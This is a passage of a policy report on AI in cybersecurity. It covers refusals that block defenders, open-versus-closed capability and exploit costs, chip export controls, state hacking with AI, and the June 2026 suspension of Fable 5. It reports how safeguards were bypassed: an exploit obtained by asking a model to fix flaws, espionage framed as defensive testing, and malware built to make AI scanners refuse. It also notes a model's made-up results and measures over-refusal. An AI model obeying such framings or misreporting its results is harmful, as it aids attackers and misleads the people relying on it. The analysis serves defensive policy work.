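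The case is still good evidence that safeguards can stop a legitimate responder at a bad moment. But the attacker was not a criminal with a modified open model, and an older open model was good enough to analyze the attack. The intrusion also shows what frontier models can do without refusals, which is why developers build refusals in. Their full hacking ability reached an outside company without anyone stealing the models.

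### How often safeguards block defenders

Neither a single incident nor the published rates show how common the problem is. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced requests that most defenders seldom make, and Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, covers all users. Incident responders need to know how often a model refuses to read an attacker's commands, and that rate could be far higher than 5%.

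WWT calls on developers to measure and publish how often they block legitimate security work. Anthropic says it wants defenders to be able to scan their code with its models, and it has asked outsiders to comment on what it should allow and what it should block. Scanning code is the easier case because a request to find mistakes in a program looks less like an attack than a log full of stolen passwords and working exploits.

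Attackers can also exploit the refusals. WWT describes malicious programs that contain forbidden material only to make an AI scanner refuse to read them. In tests by the internet company Cloudflare, detection accuracy fell as low as 12% when attackers used messages aimed at AI models and also hid the harmful code in large files. Because the attackers combined these methods, that result can't be attributed to refusals alone. A security team can protect itself by treating a refusal as a reason to inspect the file and by also using conventional scanners.

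### What verification and monitoring restore

The usual reply is that defenders can get permission by verifying who they are. WWT recommends this and says some applicants to the Anthropic and OpenAI programs report approval within a business day. But a company that applies only after discovering a break-in may still be approved too late to prevent the damage. Hugging Face's intruders did their work over a weekend.

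Approval may not cover the work either. WWT notes that some categories stay blocked for everyone, including ransomware, mass removal of data, and "command-and-control", the means by which intruders direct machines they have taken over. The material Hugging Face needed to analyze included traces of command-and-control, so a verified account would have solved its problem only if the safeguards could distinguish analyzing such a system from building one. On OpenAI's newest general models, the Blue tier doesn't reduce refusals.

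Developers sometimes loosen these limits. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Loosening safeguards too far is easier to correct than releasing an open model, because the developer can tighten them again the next day.

Saxe would go further, giving wide access to closed models and relying on monitoring. If he is right that monitoring keeps attackers away, blanket refusals mostly burden defenders.

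The evidence for this deterrent is mixed. WWT mentions an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, so at least one serious group used a closed model and was caught by monitoring. If Anthropic's distillation claims are correct, thousands of false accounts also used Claude heavily before anyone stopped them. Developers can count the attackers they catch on their own services but not those running open models in private. A lack of known cases on open models would therefore be poor evidence that attackers prefer closed ones, and the known cases on closed models don't show how many attackers the monitoring deterred.

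Monitoring also works better against a long attack, which gives the developer many chances to notice, than against someone who needs a single exploit and may have it before anyone reviews the account. Refusals are most useful when one answer does most of the harm. Monitoring can replace more of them when an attacker would have to keep using the model.

### When the better model is the less useful one

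A rough calculation shows how many refusals it takes to cancel a closed model's advantage. Let c be the closed model's success rate when it answers, o the open model's success rate, and f the share of tasks the closed model refuses. If the open model refuses nothing, the closed one is less useful when

c × (1 − f) < o

or when f is greater than 1 − o/c. Test scores from CAISI and Z.ai give these break-even points:

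| Closed model | Open model | Kind of work | Refusals that cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Writing exploits (CAISI's scores) | 44% |
| Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits (Z.ai's scores) | 30% |
| Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Finding known flaws (Z.ai's scores) | None needed |

The last two rows matter most to people who use Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. If its safeguards block more than about 30% of a defender's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 would complete more of them. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding known flaws even before accounting for blocked requests. The benchmarks give partial credit and don't cover incident response, so the percentages are only a guide.

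Refusals disrupt long jobs more than short ones. If a model refuses 5% of requests independently, a job that takes 20 requests has a 36% chance of finishing without a refusal. Real refusals tend to cluster, and people can often rephrase a request or do one step by hand. But an agent that works unattended may stop, which could mean hours of delay during an intrusion.

A defender with both kinds of model can avoid most of this loss by using the closed model for the tasks it allows and an open one for the rest, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face recommends having an open model tested and ready before an incident. The company had the hardware and engineers to set one up during the emergency, but a small hospital would not have them.

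Organizations are therefore most likely to have less usable capability than their attackers if they have only an ordinary, unverified account on a closed model and nobody who can run an open one. Their disadvantage is greatest when they need to analyze an attack or check whether an exploit works on their systems. The closed model will usually help them review their own code, and they may do better with it than an attacker does with GLM-5.3.

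## Computing budgets on each side

If two sides have the same model, the one that can afford to run it far more has the greater ability. A user can let a model work on a problem for minutes or days, and can run one copy or thousands. Zuckerberg and Saxe both count defenders' greater computing power as a reason for confidence. That power helps only if defenders have enough of it to search everything they need to protect, while an attacker may need to search very little.

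### What a bigger budget adds

Developers measure a model's work in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, and tracked how far each one got. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it stalled at step 11, and using the rest of its tokens made little difference.

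Raising a model's effort setting can also let it complete a task it would otherwise fail. *Security research & insights* describes a test in which the security company Hacktron had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Chrome exploit at two settings, Medium and the more intensive Ultra. Only Ultra produced a complete chain of exploits. The whole test, which also included the model Grok 4.5, used about 2.1 billion tokens, equivalent to 21 full runs of AISI's network.

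Users can also simply try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. If those are their true success rates, Mythos Preview has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, and K3 needs about 26 runs for the same chance. A bigger budget can therefore make up for a weaker model when the target allows repeated attempts, but not when the model can't do the task at all. It also doesn't necessarily close the gap between open and closed models, since both can use the extra tokens. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its short tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models as before.

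### What the money buys

Published costs range from about a dollar to more than $100,000:

| What the money paid for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| The same run on GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| The same run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| An attack on Chrome using two known flaws | $20.40 |
| One attack on a current version of Firefox, after the research | $1,000 |
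| All the research on attacking Firefox | Over $100,000 |
| Failed attempts to attack Chrome in the same way | $100,000 |

The first three figures come from AISI and use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. It also compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro is about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per run but 45 times cheaper per solved task, probably because it needs more tokens for the same work. These savings apply only to tasks that the cheaper model can do reliably.

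The $20.40 attack comes from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, information about two known flaws. In eight hours, the model combined the flaws into a reliable attack that got past a memory protection called pointer authentication. The researcher spent about 20 minutes supervising it. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) gives the same cost, calculated at Z.ai's prices. Both outlets repeat Anthropic's result, and neither mentions anyone else reproducing it.

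The attack would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. Google had fixed one of the two flaws, CVE-2026-11645, on June 9, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026), more than two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Criminals had been exploiting that flaw before the fix. Old Chrome flaws can still be useful to attackers because other programs contain parts of the browser and may update them late. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* mentions Discord, Teams and Notion as programs the company had studied for this reason.

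Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI attempted the harder task of breaking into the then-current version of Chrome, as they had done with Firefox by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 was not given two suitable flaws, so it had to work out which fixes revealed something useful and then get past the browser's other protections. On recent versions of Firefox, it managed this only by using a second, unpublished flaw. Chrome may have had no such combination that GLM-5.3 could find.

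The figures also cover different work. Anthropic's $20.40 covers one successful attack and excludes the work of choosing the flaws. Epoch's $100,000 covers a whole research project that failed. Its Firefox project also cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions it broke into, but an attacker who already had the working setup could break into a seventh for about $1,000. If criminals share or sell a setup, others could therefore attack much more cheaply than the group that developed it.

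Ament and colleagues don't regard their failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The failure does show that $20.40 is not the usual cost of breaking into Chrome.

### Why defenders may gain more from computing power

The largest software companies own or rent huge numbers of AI chips. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that American companies had the most chips and data "so far". Few criminal groups could match Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, which would buy almost 1.2 million runs of 100 million tokens each at the price of Opus 4.6, though fewer on a more expensive model such as Mythos Preview.

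Defenders can also make better use of each search. The owner of closed software can search it for flaws before release, when outsiders don't have the program. One repair then protects every customer, and the owner doesn't have to search unchanged code again until a better model is available.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) adds that AI can help defenders with speed and scale. Intruders often finish before people have understood the first alarm, but AI systems can respond faster and watch a large network around the clock. Withers thought these advantages would tend to favor defenders at the margin, even if attackers had the same capabilities.

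However, a company that owns a million chips may not use them to look for flaws. It can earn money by renting the same chips to customers, and if its software fails, its customers bear much of the damage. Even if the company does look for flaws, a hospital benefits only if the search covers software the hospital uses.

### Why attackers may gain more

Withers warns that AI security tools may lose a cost advantage of ordinary software. Once a company has bought a conventional scanner, running it on more code costs almost nothing. A frontier model costs money every time it runs, so the bill grows with the amount of code and the number of machines to protect. Defenders may be unable to afford the best model for all their code and machines, while an attacker can afford to run it on one small part. AI tools would then be like human experts, who are too expensive to examine everything.

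Falling prices only partly solve this problem. Withers reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. But developers still charge tens of dollars per million output tokens for their most advanced models, and those models do better the longer they run. Defenders can soon afford the best search that was available a year earlier, but the attackers they fear most may be paying for a better one.

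The argument depends on flaws being practically inexhaustible, which Withers thinks is true of complex software as people now write it. If a thorough search could find nearly all of them, defenders would need to pay for that search only once and then keep up with changes to the software. Withers also says he gives the attackers' side more space because the consequences would be serious, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

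Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a related argument about which organizations attackers will choose. Many companies rely on what Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". A software firm with 50 employees rarely faces expert hackers because there are few of them and they have more valuable targets. If a model does the hardest parts of an attack cheaply, attacking that firm becomes worthwhile too. The firm then has to review more alerts and investigate more incidents, while each additional attempt costs the attacker little.

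Irregular gives no cost figures and doesn't say how many more attacks to expect. The Firefox result makes the prediction plausible, because a $1,000 exploit could pay for itself with one modest theft. But the exploit is only part of the cost of a crime, because the attacker also has to get people to visit the malicious page, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest.

### Searching all of a program or one part of it

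The following example combines these arguments. Suppose a program has 2,000 parts, and 200 of them contain one serious flaw each. The owner uses Opus 4.6 at $85 per 100-million-token run, and the attacker uses GLM-5.2 at $46. With either model, a single run on a faulty part has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. All numbers except the two prices are invented.

An attacker who tries parts at random will find a flaw about once in every 100 runs, at a cost of $4,600. The owner can raise that cost by searching every part first and repairing what it finds:

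| Owner's runs on each part | Owner's cost | Flaws left | Attacker's average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 200 | $4,600 |
| 10 | $1.7 million | 70 | $13,200 |
| 20 | $3.4 million | 24 | $38,000 |
| 40 | $6.8 million | 3 | $311,000 |

The owner always spends far more than the attacker. The owner's first $1.7 million raises the attacker's cost by less than $9,000. But the owner's cost grows in proportion to the number of runs, while the attacker's grows exponentially, so doubling the owner's spending from $3.4 million to $6.8 million multiplies the attacker's cost by about eight.

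The number of users matters too. If the program has 200 million users, as Firefox does, $6.8 million comes to 3.4 cents per user. If 1% of the parts change each month, the owner can give the new code the same treatment for $68,000 a month.

A small open-source project is much worse off. With 20 parts and two flaws, it would also need $68,000 for 40 runs on each part, and its volunteers probably don't have the money. The attacker's average cost is still $4,600 if nobody has searched the code. Cheaper computing reduces both costs by the same proportion, so the project may be able to afford a thorough search, but more people can also afford the attack.

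The example favors the owner because it assumes that every run is independent, but repeated runs of the same model tend to find many of the same flaws. The fortieth search would therefore add less than the table suggests, and an attacker with a different model might find the remaining flaws more easily. An owner with a large budget would do better to spread it over several models.

The table also omits the time people spend reviewing findings. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the CyberGym benchmark paper, in which people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws, or one for about every 84 crashes. Newer systems can do much better, since outside firms confirmed 94% of the Glasswing findings they reviewed, but people still have to review them. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported a flaw in Firefox after 20 minutes of searching, three Anthropic researchers checked it before Mozilla's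 developers could start on a repair.

Attackers also have to sort through false leads, but they can stop at the first flaw that works. In the example, the owner who makes 40 runs on each part has to confirm and repair about 197 flaws without breaking the program. If each took $5,000 of staff time, the repairs would add almost $1 million to the bill. This is a modest extra cost for a company that can afford the search, but volunteers would struggle to do the work even with free computing power.

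### Why the largest investors get there first

So far the comparison has treated prices as fixed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as they fall. Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The paper distinguishes an "access effect", in which more people can afford to reach that level, from a "performance effect", in which everyone can reach a higher level with the money they already had.

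Because both effects operate at once, the largest investors tend to discover new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread. Suppose that training a model to write exploits costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls tenfold each year. A group with $1 million could afford to train an equivalent model after two years. If the cost falls only threefold each year, the group must wait a little over four years. In the meantime, the large investor can learn what the model can do, and governments and companies can prepare defenses before the capability becomes widely available.

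This is one of the better arguments for the advantage version of the defense argument, because defenders get a lead without anyone having to plan it. It also explains why the lead is temporary. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that as costs fall, criminal groups and less capable states will gain access to systems that run whole attacks by themselves.

Open-weight models shorten the delay considerably. Once Z.ai had paid to train GLM-5.3 and published the weights, an attacker needed only enough money to run it. The delay then depends on how soon the second or third best-funded developer catches up and decides to publish. For exploit writing, that took less than five months. The argument also assumes that the largest investors use their lead for defense, but some of the organizations with the most computing power may want to attack.

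### Chip controls

Governments can try to lengthen the lead by restricting the supply of computing power. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still use such chips in data centers abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

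The rule will do little to stop people from running models they already have. An attack that costs $1,000 takes too little computing power to stand out, and criminals can rent it under a false name or use hijacked cloud computers.

Slowing the development of new open models is a more realistic aim. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely. The rule requires licenses, so some access may continue, and Moonshot has reason to emphasize the damage.

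A longer delay could give defenders much more time. In the earlier illustration, the 145-day lead in exploit writing left them only about 20 days to publish fixes early enough. Doubling the lead to 290 days would give them about 165. But one developer's slower schedule would not double the lead if another released a comparable model sooner, and the rule doesn't prevent companies outside China from publishing weights. Upgrades that reuse an existing base model, as GLM-5.3 did, may also need less computing power than building a new one, so chip controls might delay them less.

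Limits on chip access also harm foreign defenders. In the worked example, the attacker needs about 100 runs to find a flaw, while the owner uses 80,000 to remove nearly all 200. If a chip shortage limited everyone to 10,000 runs, the attacker would hardly be affected, but the owner could search each part only five times and would leave about 118 flaws in place. A Chinese software company that loses access to overseas chips could be in this position, and so could its customers in other countries.

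The harm may extend to American software, since Z.ai and its partners found flaws in Windows, Android and macOS. Defenders elsewhere who rely on Chinese open models would also have to wait longer for better ones. These harms are easier to justify if the controls delay the models that attackers want, which depends partly on enforcement. Withers recommends giving the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, enough resources to enforce them.

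## Governments that get access first or cut it off

Besides controlling chips, a government can influence who has the stronger model by getting a model before the public does or by ordering the developer to switch it off. Neither step clearly helps defenders, because a government is usually an attacker too. It protects its own networks and breaks into other countries', and it sometimes knows of a flaw that would be useful for either purpose.

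### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

An agency that finds a flaw nobody else knows about can tell the software's maker or keep it secret and use it for spying. In the United States, agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the most sensitive US government networks. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to their work.

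Officials from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury then discuss the flaw, and vote if they can't agree. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider every year. Some flaws don't go through the normal review, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts disclosure.

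A government that keeps a software flaw secret can end up exposing others to serious attacks. For years the NSA used an exploit called EternalBlue, which relied on a flaw in Windows. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft published a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the exploit online in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread through English hospitals and many other organizations that had not installed the fix. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

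AI makes such secrets harder to keep. In the RAND study of a private collection of zero days, other people disclosed 5.76% of the flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else will disclose a given flaw within five years is about 26%. If AI quadrupled the yearly rate, the chance would be about 73%. An agency would then give up less by disclosing a flaw, because it would probably lose it soon anyway, and keeping it secret would put the public at greater risk. But an agency with a strong model can quickly find replacements, so it may always have some flaws it prefers to keep.

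China's government learns of many flaws that private companies discover. Under a regulation in force since September 2021, companies that make network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish details before a fix is available, and the only foreigners they may tell are the product's makers. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso found that the reports reached partner bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency.

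Chinese companies must report a flaw in their products to the state within two days of learning of it. A fix usually takes much longer to write and install, so the state may know of the flaw while most machines still have it. AI could greatly increase the number of these reports. Z.ai found more than 2,000 flaws while testing GLM-5.3, and any Chinese company that learned of one in its own product would have had to report it.

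The United States has also begun to collect more software flaws from companies, which so far report them voluntarily. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a vulnerability clearinghouse run by several agencies, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. A clearinghouse could reduce the duplicate reports that now burden maintainers. It would also give the government a large collection of unrepaired flaws, so its value to defenders depends partly on whether agencies that conduct attacks can see them.

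### How states have used AI to attack

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the best-known state-linked case, in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators deceived the model by presenting the attacks as defensive security testing. They aimed it at about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including exploiting flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output sometimes included made-up results, so people had to check it.

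Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". It could see the accounts and the instructions, so it is a good source on how the group used the model. Outsiders have a harder time judging the evidence for who employed the group, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had sent Ukrainian officials a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. Earlier, in February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed the accounts of five groups linked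 to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which had mostly used the models for preparatory work such as research, translation and help with code.

All of these groups used publicly available models. The GTG-1002 operators needed only ordinary accounts and a false story, which is a problem for any rule that tries to exclude foreign spies by nationality. The known cases probably underrepresent the most capable states, which can run models privately where no company will notice.

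### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to block foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and as a result nobody could use one of them for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. It had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless security requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

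Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The Commerce Department required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

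Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. In later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If those results are right, the order withheld a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

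Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a minor bypass can be a sign of a more serious one. The company itself expected someone to eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. That would be a reason for officials to want time to investigate. It is a weaker reason to suspend a public model without published criteria, especially since Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government and AISI before launch.

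The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In three published opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. The letter cited the danger of foreign military intelligence, under rules that name countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to citizens of every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

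On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic then restored the model for a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

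The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so defenders who used Fable 5 got back a somewhat less useful model.

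### Who lost access, and for how long

The interruption was shorter for some defenders than for others:

| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| The public, in all countries | Fable 5 | About 19 days |
| Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds | Fable 5 | Slightly more than 19 days |
| US organizations approved on June 26 | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Other vetted partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days |
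| Some early partners | Mythos Preview | None |

The last row comes from The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Those partners could keep searching their code with the model they had used since the spring. Most others could go back to Opus 4.8. Many defenders therefore still had an older model after losing the newest one, which they had used for only three days.

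The suspension still hurt some customers. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a security advisory firm, said many companies with Mythos had been using it to find flaws and test defensive methods. She said the halt would cut this early period short. Companies could also lose a tool without knowing they depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for internal software that automatically sent requests to the suspended models.

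Eighteen days is about an eighth of the 145-day lead that Mythos Preview gave defenders. Losing days at the start of that lead is worse than losing them later, because the earliest fixes have the most time to reach users. The order also did not slow attackers who used open models, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that same month.

### Defending with models another country can switch off

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, see the suspension as a warning to every country without a frontier developer. They argue that advanced models are becoming part of national cyber defense. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run these models, and either government can cut off foreign users within days. Attackers can still get capable models by downloading open weights or opening accounts under false names. A country could therefore lose its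 best defensive tools while facing attackers who have similar ones.

Few countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They recommend spending tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that can run open-weight models for government and critical infrastructure. Organizations should use at least two suppliers, keep a copy of an open model's weights, and regularly practice switching to it. Governments should also negotiate guarantees of access, including advance consultation and published criteria for restrictions.

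The closest historical comparison is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and even after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Money alone may not buy that kind of independence in AI. Britain increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in a year, but its main AI supercomputer still draws only about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

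The June order is strong evidence that access can disappear without warning, but weaker evidence that a government will use the power to cut off access against its allies, since Americans lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else. From June 26 to at least June 30, some American organizations had Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting, which is the clearest case of discrimination by nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski worry about a country losing access for months or years. That has not happened, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

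A cut-off would also leave much of a country's defense intact, because the country would still receive fixes to shared software such as Windows. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, and that a country with little money should fix those first. A cut-off would most harm local software makers, incident responders, and agencies that write their own software.

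Open-weight models have also become a better fallback since the earlier assessment, which used Kimi K3 as its main example. Kimi K3 is much weaker at writing exploits than the later GLM-5.3. A country that loses access to closed models can now use roughly the same tools as attackers who rely on open ones. That may be enough for the parity version of the defense argument if the country installs fixes quickly, but the country no longer has the head start that the advantage version requires.

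Open-weight models are an imperfect fallback. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, so stored weights are of little use without the hardware and people to run them. Access to new open models could also end. In July, amid reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking them to keep the models available. China could also stop its developers from publishing weights, for example if someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests.

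### Which agencies and allies had access

Government access can mean permission to test a model or to use it for defense. The testing is better documented. CAISI ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. After the suspension, Anthropic also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

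Public accounts are much vaguer about defensive use. The Next Web includes the US government among the roughly 200 organizations with Mythos Preview, but that could mean anything from one testing team to many agencies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt thought federal agencies appeared less involved than technology companies in the developers' programs. They want the White House budget office to have each agency identify where it needs such models, so the government can negotiate access for several agencies at once. They also note that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so an agency with a large network might not be able to afford to use it everywhere, even with permission.

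In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the label barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Some of the largest networks in the country may therefore have gone without Mythos over a dispute unrelated to their security needs.

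Allied governments have had less reliable access than American ones. Britain's AISI tests Anthropic's models before release, but this doesn't give British hospitals or power companies permission to use them. The June order made no exception for allies and interrupted access to Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing's foreign partners. An earlier US framework, from January 2025, would have given 18 close allies preferential treatment, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

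### A weakness that only some governments understand

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public doesn't know how long the government knew before the announcement.

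Others found out in stages. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*) that the agency had learned of a discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's head, wrote that his company had received a briefing. The public got its first outline on December 2, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and can withstand quantum computers. That evening, eight technology companies gave similar advice to everyone.

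The public messages were confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other government bodies said on the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

Secrecy protects users better here than with most software flaws, because nobody has to publish a patch that attackers could study. The post-quantum standards already exist, so an organization can adopt them without learning what is wrong with the old algorithms. Publishing the attack method now would help anyone with enough computing power attack systems that have not yet switched.

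Even a vague warning reveals something about the weakness, however. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from the first day. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred that the main problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, a common method of protecting connections, and that RSA, an older method, might still serve as a stopgap. Prince advised people to assume that anything using either was affected. Skilled attackers can make the same inferences and know where to start looking, while defenders have to decide which systems to move first without being sure which are in danger.

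Governments that know the details can use the weaknesses to spy as well as protect themselves against them. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later. An agency that understood the weaknesses could do the same with other countries' messages, and a later switch to new standards would not protect anything it had already recorded. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States or Britain has used the weaknesses this way. If the NSA had mainly wanted to exploit them, it would have done better to say nothing, since its warning is making the old algorithms less common. But the agency can urge Americans to switch quickly and still benefit when foreign networks switch slowly. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", which would put foreign ministries at more risk than bank customers.

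The same discoveries have reportedly led the US government to restrict models before release. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). Constantin adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models (*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, 2026). Reuters reported that AI companies had paused cryptography research under NSA pressure. On December 8 the agency denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping the companies protect themselves from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*, 2026).

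A pause would help defenders only if other countries didn't find the weaknesses in the meantime. Two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, although the companies don't say in their statement whether they found the same ones. Anthropic quotes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies are still adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also hinder outside researchers trying to work out what needs replacing.

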